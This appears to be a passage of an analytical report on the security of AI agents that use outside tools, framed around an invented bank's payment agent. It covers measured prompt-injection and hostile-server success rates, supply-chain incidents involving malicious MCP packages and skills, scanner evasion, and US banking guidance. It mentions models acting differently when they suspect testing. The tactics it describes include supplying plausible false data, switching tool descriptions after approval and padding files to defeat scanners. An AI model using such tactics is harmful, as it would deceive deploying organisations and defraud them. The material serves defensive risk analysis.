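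The attacks succeeded in 69.5% of the remaining sessions, and in 73.8% of the financial ones. On the financial tasks, they succeeded least often against GPT-5 (64.4%) and most often against o4-mini (84.0%). The rate for Claude Opus 4.8, one of the newer models in the test, was 68.2%, close to GPT-5's.

These averages combine very different kinds of attack. When the server returned genuine data about the wrong company or place, the attack succeeded in 90.6% of sessions. Reversing a result, for example from "pass" to "fail", succeeded in 87.9%, and shifting numbers gradually over several calls in 77.1%. But attempts to make the agent fetch secrets such as access keys in one step succeeded in only 5% to 11% of sessions, depending on the model. Collecting secrets piece by piece succeeded in between 0% of sessions for GPT-5 and 54.8% for Claude Opus 4.8.

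The average includes an attack in which the server stopped supplying data. This attack succeeded between 94% and 100% of the time, as one would expect when the agent has no other source. That is a real problem for a bank with invoices to pay, but the bank would notice the stoppage.

Two other attacks, which removed the notes telling the agent which data to keep private, succeeded in 90.8% and 94.3% of sessions. The models mostly refused when a server told them to fetch secrets, but they readily disclosed restricted data once the warning was gone. In the invented bank, a tool's author might therefore get more data from the agent by omitting a warning from a result than by adding an instruction to it.

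Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that the agent accepts false data because the server is honest at first. Their results don't establish this, since they include no comparison with a server that is hostile from the first call. The models might have accepted the same false data immediately. The clearer advantage of an honest start is that it gets the tool through the bank's own tests.

All the tasks involved reading, and none involved irreversible actions such as payments. An agent might be more careful before making a payment, but the invented bank's outside tools also only read. The bank's own tool makes the payment later, when the false account number is already in the context as an ordinary fact about the invoice.

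### What newer models resist

A bank could object that these experiments used models it would no longer choose. None tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. Both companies have reported that their recent models resist prompt injection better than earlier ones.

Such comparisons usually start with AgentDojo (2024), a test environment by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues. In its banking tasks, an agent pays bills and reads account records that contain planted text meant to redirect it. The tools themselves are trustworthy, and the attack comes from other people's text, as with the fraudster's white-on-white invoice. AgentDojo's original success rates are for 2024 models and are now out of date. *MCP-ITP* cites it as earlier evidence that more capable models can be easier to mislead, which fits the Qwen3 results, but later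 tests of instructions hidden in data suggest that more capable models are harder to mislead.

*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of test results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes an independent comparison by the security firm Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. Across 19 scenarios, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, about 14% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.1% against Mythos Preview.

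Models' resistance to prompt injection has continued to improve. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document reporting the results of safety tests, Anthropic called it the company's most robust model to date on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection, meaning injection through material that the agent reads. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 show improved resistance to direct prompt injection, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which still advises treating all outside content as untrusted data. A hostile tool author would attack indirectly, through such content.

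Laboratory rates may also differ from rates in use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. A model that suspects a test might be more careful during it. No one has shown that this explains the low injection rates, and training against injection is enough to explain much of the gain. Still, a bank should expect its own agent to do somewhat worse than the published figure.

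Even if the published figures carried over exactly, they would cover only part of what an author can do. Prompt-injection tests measure whether a model follows an instruction it should ignore. A model can learn to recognise such an instruction because it appears where data should be, concerns something other than the task, and often asks for secrets or an unusual action. An instruction from an invoice reader to send the payment credential to a stranger has all these features.

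A false account number gives the model no sign that anything is wrong. The agent asked for an account number, and the tool that supplies them returned one in the right format. The bank wants the agent to use that number, just as it does with every honest invoice. A model that distrusted all such numbers could not make any payments. Training a model to ignore instructions in data does not teach it which data are true.

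The experiments show the same split. In the A2M tests, GPT-5 never revealed a key or changed the settings, but it failed some tasks because of what the tool returned. In *TrustShiftProbe*, a hostile server got GPT-5 to fetch secrets in fewer than 8% of sessions for one kind of attack and in none for another, but GPT-5 accepted data about the wrong company or place in 92% of sessions.

Models can sometimes catch a false result by reasoning. If the invoice reader reports a total that doesn't match the line items, or a bank account in a country where the supplier has never done business, a capable model may stop and request confirmation. GPT-5 accepted reversed results in 67.5% of sessions, and in the rest it either found the right answer or flagged the problem. Claude Opus 4.8, the newer model, accepted them in every session. The ability to catch false results does not seem to improve automatically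 with each generation, as the ability to refuse instructions has.

How much reasoning can help depends on what other information the model has. If the bank's supplier records are in the context, the model can compare the account number with the one paid last month. If the model has only the reader's output, even a strong model can't distinguish a false number from a true one when the false number fits the rest of the invoice.

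### Why a low average means less against repeated attempts

A tool's author gets a new chance to attack at every call, so even a 0.1% success rate per attempt can add up to a large risk. Suppose that the invented bank's invoice reader plants an instruction in each of the day's 400 results, and that each instruction has an independent 0.1% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999^400, or about 33%. Over a working week of 2,000 invoices, it is about 86%.

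The assumption of independence is doubtful, and it can overstate or understate the risk. An average of 0.1% could mean that every attack text has a one-in-a-thousand chance each time, or that one text in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. In the second case, an author gains nothing by repeating a text that fails, while an author who has found the one that works succeeds at the first attempt.

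In published tests, repeating an attack helped in some settings but not in others. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some situations evidently withstood them all. With the safeguards on, the success rate over 200 attempts was still 57.1%. When the same model worked as a coding agent with a restricted set of tools, all 200 attempts failed.

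The best evidence against the worry about retries comes from tests of one model, Mythos Preview, in the 19 scenarios of the Gray Swan comparison. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that attackers' success rate stayed near zero even after 100 attempts, whereas independent attempts with a 0.1% chance of success each would have brought it to almost 10%.

But an attacker isn't limited to a fixed set of scenarios. An author who knows or can guess which model a bank uses can run the same model privately, revise the tool until the attack works, and only then publish it, so the bank would see just one attempt. In the A2M experiment, developing a malicious tool for one task and one aim cost about $3 in model fees on average. GLM-4.6 was an easier target than a late-2026 model would be, so the price against a current model could be far higher, but an author who hopes to reach an account with $40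 million in it can afford many attempts.

Attempts on the live agent are riskier for the author. Each failed instruction stays in the host's logs, and a model that recognises one may report it to a person. If the bank reads those reports, an author who plants 400 instructions a day is likely to lose access to the agent within a day or two. Occasional attempts would be harder to notice but would take longer to succeed.

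The author of the invoice reader can avoid the low success rates of planted instructions by returning a different account number instead. In *TrustShiftProbe*, the most comparable attack returned genuine data about the wrong company or place, and it worked about nine times in ten.

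## What checking a tool in advance can show

The model may not detect a false account number, so the bank would do better to reject a hostile tool before the agent calls it. According to Premise 2, checks before use do not establish how a tool will behave later. Whether that is true depends on the check, because vetting combines three questions: who made the tool (provenance), whether the copy in use is the one the bank approved (integrity), and what the tool will do when it runs (behaviour).

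The answers are independent of each other. The invented bank could know the invoice reader's author personally and run exactly the copy its engineers approved, without knowing how that copy handles an unusually large invoice.

| Method | Question it answers | Invoice reader (the bank runs it) | Registry lookup (its author runs it) | Screening service (under contract) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review: people read the source | Behaviour | Possible | Not possible for the code on the server | Only if the supplier agrees |
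| Automated scanning: software looks for signs of malice | Behaviour | Covers code and description | Covers the description and sample answers | Covers the description and sample answers |
| Signing: the publisher adds a cryptographic mark | Provenance and integrity | Works if the author signs releases | Can identify the server, but not its code | Can identify the server, but not its code |
| Version pinning: the bank refuses any copy but the approved one | Integrity | Works | Covers the description only | Covers the description only |
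| Approved list: the host refuses tools that are not on it | None by itself; it enforces an earlier decision | Can name an exact version | Can name only an address | Can name only an address |
| Private registry: the bank keeps its own catalogue | Integrity | Holds the approved copy | Holds only the address and description | Holds only the address and description |

### Who made the tool

Postmark, an email service, maintains an MCP server whose code is public. In September 2025 a developer copied that code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, the main public repository for JavaScript packages. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server, according to Koi, the security firm that discovered it.

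Checking who published a tool helps only if the bank also knows who should have published it. An engineer who looked up this package's publisher would have found a software engineer in Paris who used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. That would have looked reassuring unless the bank also checked whether Postmark had published the package, which it had not.

Koi warns of tools that work safely for months before becoming malicious, but The Hacker News (2025) dates this package's upload to 15 September and its malicious version to 17 September. Fifteen clean versions over such a short period were weak evidence that the package could be trusted. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. Koi guesses that about 300 organisations were affected, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. Neither source counts actual victims. The developer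 later deleted the package from npm, but that did not remove it from the machines that already had it.

A digital signature would not have helped much, because the developer of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 like any other version. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it against the file, so it proves that the key's holder released exactly that file. This protects the bank from a stranger who alters the invoice reader after the volunteer releases it, unless the stranger has also stolen the key.

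An accurate record of a package's origin can still mislead reviewers. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how, in July 2026, an attacker impersonated the makers of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. The attacker put harmless source code on GitHub for a package called paperclip-ai, but uploaded a different file by hand. An automated process on GitHub sent that file to PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. The process used OIDC, an identity standard that lets PyPI confirm which project is sending a package. PyPI could correctly confirm the project, but anyone who reviewed the project's source would not have seen the code in the package.

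Thompson needed an altered compiler to make a program differ from its source, but this attacker only had to upload a second file. A bank can avoid this attack by building its packages from the source it has reviewed, but that doesn't protect it against an altered compiler.

### Whether it is still the approved version

To pin a package, the bank records the package's version number and the file's checksum, and the bank's installation software then rejects any file with a different checksum. If the volunteer, or someone who had obtained their password, published a malicious version of the invoice reader, the bank's copy would stay the same. The bank also has to pin the packages that the reader depends on, because a change in any of them changes the code that runs.

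Pinning a package to one version keeps out fixes as well as attacks. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) notes that version 0.14.1 of MCP Inspector fixed the tool's critical flaw. A bank that had pinned an earlier version would have kept the flaw until somebody approved the new one. Pinning therefore lets a bank choose when to recheck a package, but the bank still has to recheck it.

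The registry lookup cannot be pinned in this way, because its code is on the author's machine and the bank has no file to compare. The server may report a version number, but the author chooses that number. If the code started reporting dissolved companies as active, Freestyle's fingerprint of the tool's description would not reveal it. The screening service has the same weakness.

The NSA warns that users often don't learn when a server they have approved changes. It cites a demonstration in which a malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use. The host then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages, which it had obtained through another, legitimate server.

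The NSA advises organisations to run MCP servers locally where they can, apply their strictest code review to them and keep an inventory of versions. If the lookup's author published its code, the bank could run its own copy and pin the version. That copy would still have to fetch company records, so the bank would depend on whoever keeps them. If the records came from the official register, the bank would be trusting a public body instead of an author it doesn't know.

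The security firm Noma compared hundreds of popular skills and MCP servers in May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*. Noma considers skills harder to monitor. A host can log each call to an MCP tool with its inputs and results, but a skill's instructions go into the model's context, and tracing a later action back to one of them is guesswork. Skills are less prone to silent updates, though, because they are usually static files that somebody has to update by hand. A host that is set to use the latest version of an MCP server fetches any new release each time the agent loads the server.

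This advantage comes from the static files, so a pinned MCP package has it too, and Noma recommends pinning. But a skill whose files stay the same can still give an agent new instructions. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found a skill called money-radar for advising users on banks, brokerages, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services. Each time it was used, the agent was instructed to download a list of about 60 products, with links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the agent's recommendations at any time by editing the list, without changing the skill. A bank that pins a skill or package therefore also has to stop it from loading new material while it runs.

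A marketplace listing offers less protection than a pinned file, because the publisher can replace what is behind it. The attacker who impersonated Paperclip's makers exploited this on skills.sh, a public catalogue of skills run by the software company Vercel. Zenity Labs reconstructed the dates:

- On 2 July 2026 the attacker copied Paperclip's public code, including its skills, into an account with a similar name.
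- By 5 July the copied skills were listed on skills.sh and still harmless. One of them displayed 2,264 installs.
- On 11 July the attacker added a setup document with a command that downloaded and ran a program for stealing passwords and keys. The six skills displayed 46,600 installs between them that day, and the leading one ranked eighth on the catalogue's list of trending skills.
- On 2 August Vercel and GitHub removed the skills, within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

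By then the family of skills displayed more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity doesn't know how many people that represents, because the counter doesn't identify unique users and the total adds up installs of related skills. Several of the skills individually displayed close to 300,000 installs, which would fit users installing the whole family at once. Some of the installs date from before 11 July. Noma's comparison suggests that anyone who installed a skill in those first days and never updated it would have kept the harmless instructions, but those early installs also made the skills look popular to everyone who came later.

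The same attacker was much less successful on PyPI, where other people spotted one malicious package in under two hours and another, paperclip-ai, within an hour. A bank that waited a day before installing any new package would have avoided both. That rule would not have protected the bank from the skills, which were malicious for three weeks before Zenity noticed them.

### What the tool will do

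Code review works best on small changes. An engineer comparing version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp with version 1.0.15 would have had only one new line to review. A bank that pins its packages can review every update this way, provided it has already reviewed the whole package once.

Malicious code can be hard to spot when a tool is first reviewed. Koi examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for an AI agent called OpenClaw, and reported in February 2026 that 341 were malicious, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. Most included instructions to install a fake prerequisite, sometimes in a password-protected archive that antivirus software couldn't open. Two skills hid the attack better, in one line near the middle of several hundred lines of working code for searching a prediction market. That line gave the attacker control of the machine. It ran during an ordinary search, so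 a reviewer who looked only at the installation steps would have missed it.

By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills, and the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share of the marketplace had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. These are counts of listings and don't show how many people used the skills.

ClawHub responded by adding two automated scanners. Unit 42 nevertheless found five malicious skills that were still available at some point between February and May 2026. One hid its command in a text file with 22 megabytes of padding, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. Two others used the fake prerequisite that Koi had already documented, and one of those received a "pass". Unit 42 doesn't report how many malicious skills the scanners blocked, so its five cases can't be used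 to estimate how often the scanners fail.

A wider search suggests malicious skills are much rarer elsewhere. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned about 134,000 skills from three marketplaces, including ClawHub and skills.sh. They reviewed 359 of the skills their software flagged and confirmed 131 as malicious, or about one in 1,000 of those scanned. The true number must be higher, because they set the software to raise few false alarms and concentrated on written instructions rather than code. Of the 131, 82 were disguised as something harmless, and most of those got past the two existing scanners used for comparison.

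The best measurements of scanners come from *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests run in November 2026 on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. In its default configuration, Cisco's free Skill Scanner caught 91% of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones. With an optional language model added, it caught 85% and flagged 40 harmless ones. Engineers soon learn to ignore a scanner that flags more than half of all harmless tools.

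Truong-Le and colleagues did better by running each skill in a sandbox, then giving a language model the results, the skill's text and the findings of ordinary scanning rules. Their system caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged only five harmless ones. Most of the improvement came from the sandbox.

How far a bank can rely on a pass from this system depends on where the skill came from. Suppose the system's error rates are the same everywhere as in the test. On a marketplace where 12% of skills are malicious, as on ClawHub in Koi's first audit, about one in 45 skills that passed would still be malicious. Where one in 1,000 is malicious, about one in 6,000 skills that passed would be malicious, but so would only about one in 100 of those flagged. A bank gains more from avoiding a bad marketplace than from scanning the skills it finds there, though it can do both.

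A sandbox run also shows only what a tool does during that run. In these tests a language model chose which harmless actions to try, and it could choose others next time. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that seeing no malicious action is not enough to call a skill benign. The servers in *TrustShiftProbe* could pass a short sandbox test because Rostamzadeh and colleagues programmed them to return genuine data at first.

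The bank can also test the tool's results. If the invoice reader handles 1,000 old invoices without a mistake, the bank can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%, as long as future invoices resemble the old ones. At 400 invoices a day, an error rate of 0.3% would still mean slightly more than one wrong invoice daily. The calculation applies only to accidental errors, because a hostile author can make the tool work correctly on the test invoices.

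Reading a tool's code may be more useful than running it if the tool returns false data. Scanners mostly look for credential theft, hidden downloads and data sent to unknown addresses. An invoice reader can replace one account number with another without doing any of these, and its code could look like ordinary text processing. A person who reads the code carefully might ask why it contains an account number.

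### What official guidance asks for

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). One of its scenarios is similar to that of the invented bank. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the agent carried out every action under its own identity.

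The agencies ask organisations to verify that outside components come from trusted sources. They warn of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a tool under a legitimate tool's name or a similar one. They also recommend consulting the US guidance on software bills of materials, which list the components in a piece of software. The bank in the example could use such a list to see which other volunteers' packages the invoice reader contains.

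To protect integrity, the guidance recommends a registry of third-party components and an approved list that names both tools and versions. It also recommends that components be up to date when an organisation adopts them, which can conflict with keeping an older version that the organisation has already checked. To address this, the guidance calls for regular verification of the listed versions, but it doesn't explain how to verify that a tool is secure.

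The agencies come closest to addressing behaviour when they recommend logging tool use and automatically restricting an agent's permissions if it does something unexpected. Both measures take effect after the tool is in use. The agencies also want tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language. This would remove the word "approved" from an impostor's listing, but not a false statement in neutral wording.

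Elsewhere the guidance recommends cryptographic attestation for agents, in which software proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code. The same method could extend integrity checks to a server that a tool's author runs, but only if the author cooperates, and the volunteer who runs a free registry lookup has little reason to set it up.

The agencies don't treat any of these checks as sufficient. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out giving an agent access to $40 million.

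### Writing the description from the code

The strongest reply to premise 2 is that a bank can work out what a tool does from its code, so it doesn't have to trust the author's description. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that does this for MCP tools written in Python or TypeScript. The software discards the author's description and generates a new one in three stages.

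The software first finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, then traces every other function it can reach. A language model then removes the code that can never run for this tool. In one spreadsheet server, the code for drawing charts could change their style, but the tool never used that option. Without the removal step, even Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly concluded that the tool offered it.

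In the second stage, a language model writes a description from the remaining code. A hostile author could try to influence that model too, so the software first deletes all comments, shortens names in the code to 20 characters and filters out promotional words such as "best".

Finally, the software tests the new description by running the tool. It turns each claim it can check into a small task, has an agent carry it out and deletes any claim that proves false. For example, a model had written that a spreadsheet tool adds a missing equals sign to a formula. When the agent tried a formula without one, the tool returned an error, and the software corrected the description.

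Ye and colleagues tested the method on 52 tools from 12 servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the tool authors' descriptions and 87.7% with the generated ones. Generating a description with the cheapest commercial model took about 26 seconds and cost just over a cent. In seven publicly known cases of tool poisoning, the generated descriptions contained none of the harmful instructions or misleading claims.

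Ye and colleagues also simulated an attacker who rewrote the names in a tool's code over 15 rounds so that agents would prefer it to an otherwise identical tool. Agents chose the altered tool 45% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and the attacker didn't improve over the rounds. The descriptions were worse at revealing what a tool lacked. When the researchers removed the security checks from a tool, agents still chose it over the original in about 42% of cases.

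TRUSTDESC needs the source code, so it can't help with the registry lookup unless the author publishes the code and the bank runs its own copy. The screening firm would have to hand over its source code. Ye and colleagues excluded remote and closed-source tools from the start. They dropped eight of the 20 servers they had sampled because those servers were remote or required a paid account.

They also assume that the tool's code is not overtly malicious, arguing that attackers rarely put malicious code in tools and that existing scanners can catch it. The real cases make this assumption doubtful. The attack in postmark-mcp was a line of code, and the best system in the November tests missed 12 of 80, though those tests were on skills rather than MCP servers.

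TRUSTDESC would reliably remove a false payment rule that the author had hidden in the invoice reader's description, but it would not stop the code from returning the wrong account number. A generated description might mention the substitution if the language model detected it in the code, but Ye and colleagues did not test tools of that kind.

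## What due diligence, contracts and supervision establish

Even if a bank can't tell from a tool's code what the tool will do, it can investigate the supplier and make the supplier pay for its failures. Banks did this with suppliers long before they had agents, and they call it third-party risk management. According to premise 3, this process can move or compensate a loss but not prevent it. How much the process can do depends on who wrote the tool.

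### How a bank gains confidence in a supplier

The main American text on the subject is the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve issued in June 2023 with two other bank regulators, the OCC (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) and the FDIC (Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation). It describes five stages of a third-party relationship: planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination. Of the invented bank's three outside tools, only the sanctions-screening service fits all five.

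During planning, the bank works out what the service is for, what information it will send to the supplier, and how it would cope if it had to change supplier or do the screening itself.

Due diligence is the investigation a bank carries out before it signs a contract. The agencies list 14 subjects for it, and several bear on the three things a bank relies on in a tool's author. Background checks on key staff are evidence of honesty. Earlier work for other clients and the results of security tests are evidence of competence. Multifactor authentication and secure management of source code help a supplier keep control of its own accounts, so that one stolen password isn't enough to change the service. The bank has no such evidence about the volunteer who wrote the invoice reader.

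Banks get much of the evidence through auditors. A supplier with hundreds of customers can't let every customer's engineers inspect its systems, so it may commission a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report, in which an independent auditor describes and tests its safeguards. The auditor might confirm that two employees approve every change to the screening software. Requiring two approvals makes a rogue change less likely, but the bank still doesn't know whether a particular change was sound. The agencies advise banks to consider whether a report's scope matches the activity they are buying.

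The contract makes some of the supplier's assurances enforceable. It can give the bank the right to audit the screening firm and to have problems fixed. It can also require the firm to disclose security breaches promptly and to give notice of significant changes. The agencies' examples of such changes are mostly corporate, such as mergers, new subcontractors and the departure of key staff. They don't include new versions of the software, so the invented bank would have to ask for notice of those itself.

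Monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses the service. A yearly review is infrequent for a service the agent calls 400 times a day, since about 100,000 calls would pass between reviews. The bank could also run its own test by mixing names it knows to be on sanctions lists into the real queries. This would reveal whether the service had stopped working, but not whether an employee had rigged it to clear a single name.

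Finally, the contract can make it easier for the bank to leave the supplier by setting notice periods, requiring the supplier to return or destroy the bank's data, and specifying who pays for the move. The agencies also suggest that a bank buying software have an escrow agreement, which gives it access to the source code if, for example, the supplier becomes insolvent. The invented bank is better off with the volunteer's invoice reader on this one point, because it already has the code and can maintain it without the author.

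None of these steps passes the bank's legal responsibility to the tool's supplier. Under the guidance, a bank has to meet the same requirements whether it does the work itself or uses a third party. If the screening service clears a supplier that is under sanctions and the agent pays it, the bank has made a forbidden payment, and the contract affects only who bears the cost.

### The American rules in December 2026

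The 2023 guidance still applies, though it is not binding. On 11 September 2026 the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration proposed a replacement, which is also not binding. They later extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

The agencies believe the 2023 guidance has become a checklist, with banks heavily overseeing suppliers that pose little risk. Banks had also complained. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies*, published in May 2026, covers inconsistent application of the guidance.

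Banks are currently meant to watch most closely the suppliers that support "critical activities", and each bank decides which of its activities are critical. The proposal would have banks assess each supplier relationship instead. Under the test quoted in National Law Review's *New Proposed Risk Management Guidance*, a relationship could be higher-risk if a disruption, an attack or a breach of contract could cause a non-trivial violation of law, material financial harm or significant disruption. There must also be a material likelihood of that harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions.

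The screening service meets the first part because a wrong answer could lead the bank to pay a sanctioned party. The second part depends on the bank's own estimate of how likely the supplier is to fail, and a bank might well decide that an established firm with a good record is unlikely to fail. According to a legal analysis in National Law Review (2026), banks could move such suppliers to a lower tier and use their staff elsewhere.

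Assigning suppliers to risk tiers makes sense for outages and honest mistakes, because a supplier's record is some guide to how often they will happen. It is a poor guide to whether a tool's author is hostile, and general statistics don't help much either. Published counts put the share of agent skills that are malicious at about 0.1% to 12%, depending on the marketplace. If the chance that the invoice reader is hostile fell in that range, the expected loss from one day's diverted payments of $2 million would be between $2,000 and $240,000, a range wide enough for a bank to justify almost any tier.

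The proposal also covers suppliers' own suppliers. A screening firm's use of a subcontractor would not by itself create a relationship between the subcontractor and the bank. The bank would examine how the firm manages its subcontractors, but would not have to assess each one. Open-source authors whose packages the firm uses may not be subcontractors, since they may have no contract even with the firm. The bank can still ask the firm how it selects and updates those packages, and would probably learn more from the answer than from trying to contact the authors.

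### Why lawyers disagree about the proposal

The analysis predicting that banks will lower suppliers' tiers describes the proposal as "lighter-touch". Another, also in National Law Review, describes it as more prescriptive than its "risk-based" label suggests, because it covers a board-approved policy, due diligence procedures, contract and monitoring requirements, and processes for ending a relationship.

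The case for the lighter reading is that the text has limited force and detail. The agencies state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory action and that they generally do not expect any contract terms, even in higher-risk relationships. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds that the proposal omits the 2023 lists of factors to consider in contracts and monitoring. The proposal also lets banks leave limited-risk relationships out of their inventories.

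These passages favour the lighter reading of the text. However, the 2023 guidance also disclaimed any prescriptive intent and still became a checklist. National Law Review's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) takes a middle position, in which banks gain freedom to adapt their oversight but the underlying expectations stay much the same. It warns that the value of the promised deference to banks' judgment will depend on how examiners apply it.

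According to all the analyses, banks would remain responsible for what their suppliers do. The agencies could still act against violations of law, unsafe or unsound practices, and material risks from poor management of third parties. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists a 27 August final rule on unsafe or unsound practices. That rule defines the term in regulation, according to Mondaq's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updates To Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

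### Tools that come without a contract

For a free tool, it matters more whether the guidance applies at all. The 2023 text covers any business arrangement between a bank and another entity, "by contract or otherwise", and a third-party relationship may exist without a contract or payment. Under the proposal, an activity without a written agreement or clear consideration (the legal term for what each side gives in return for what it gets) is "unlikely" to count. The agencies have also asked for comments on limiting the guidance to written agreements.

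National Law Review's middle reading is that the definition of a third-party relationship is substantively unchanged. That is hard to accept for unpaid arrangements. One text expressly includes some of them and the other presumes they are not third-party relationships, so the two will lead to different decisions about a free service.

Under the 2023 guidance, the bank could reasonably treat the registry lookup's author as a third party, since it sends that author hundreds of queries a day and acts on the answers. The proposal would probably not cover the lookup, because the bank pays nothing for it, even if it accepted written terms to get a free key. Someone could argue that the author receives information about the bank's suppliers in return, but it would be difficult to call that clear consideration.

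Even the 2023 guidance probably does not cover the invoice reader, because a bank hardly has a business arrangement with a volunteer who may not know that it uses the package. Their only connection is the open-source licence, a standard text that lets anyone use the code and usually disclaims liability for what the code does. The proposal would be even more likely to exclude the reader, because the bank does not pay for it.

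The proposal would therefore sort tools by whether the bank pays for them before sorting them by risk. The invoice reader supplies the account numbers for $2 million of payments a day, yet the bank's third-party risk staff might never assess its author. The same staff would assess the screening firm in detail, although that firm can't redirect a payment.

This is defensible, provided the bank's software engineers know that they are responsible for packages written by volunteers. Third-party risk management works through questionnaires, audits and negotiations, and a volunteer has no audited accounts to show and no reason to answer. The engineers are better placed to deal with a package because they can read it, pin it to one version and restrict it. But in a bank where the supplier inventory triggers security reviews, a tool missing from the inventory may get no review. An approved list of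 tools and versions, like the one the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend, would fill that gap whatever the agencies decide about payment.

The bank's general duties don't depend on any of these definitions. It must operate safely and soundly and obey the law, including sanctions law, whether a supplier, a volunteer or its own staff wrote the software. If the volunteer's reader tool returns a thief's account number, the bank can't excuse the loss by showing that the volunteer wasn't a third party.

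### Guidance on models and on agents

Separate guidance covers the risk that a bank will rely on a faulty model. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC replaced their 2011 guidance with a new text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so it does not cover the invented bank's agent. The new guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

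Some of the agent's tools may still fall within the guidance's scope. The guidance defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. The registry lookup isn't a model because it only retrieves a record. An invoice reader that finds account numbers by matching text patterns isn't a model either, though one that scores possible readings by their probability comes closer to the definition.

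The screening service is the tool that most plausibly counts as a model. Names on invoices rarely match those on sanctions lists letter for letter, so a screening firm may use statistics to score how likely it is that two names belong to the same party. The guidance includes advice on validating products from outside suppliers, and the bank could follow it by testing the service on pairs of names already known to match or not. That test would validate the score but not the agent that uses it to decide whether to pay.

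In April, bankers had to work out the risks of agentic AI for themselves, as American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complains. On 4 November the OCC partly filled the gap for the banks it supervises (national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks) by publishing a framework for examiners on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers of risk, with Tier 1 for systems that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. An agent that pays 400 invoices a day without a person approving each one would probably belong in Tier 1.

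The OCC judges an agent mainly by what could go wrong and how far the agent acts alone, and less by how sophisticated its technology is. Examiners may look more closely at payment agents, and may also consider whether a model or service comes from inside the bank or from a third party, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). Like the April guidance, the framework creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

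Its treatment of suppliers is still the most useful official text for a bank that buys tools for an agent. The OCC recognises that ordinary service-level agreements and security reviews may not cover the risks of outside AI systems. As National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports, it encourages banks to consider whether a contract:

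- requires advance notice of material changes to models or AI functions;
- settles who is responsible for model errors and the harm they cause to customers;
- lets the bank monitor, test, restrict or stop the outside system.

The first item would give a bank the notice of software changes that the 2023 examples leave out, at least where the supplier's product uses AI. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that, in the OCC's view, validating a system once may not be enough if a third party can modify it later. This is close to premise 2 and applies equally to a tool without AI. The invented bank could write all three terms into its contract with the screening firm, but it has no way to get them from the free lookup's author.

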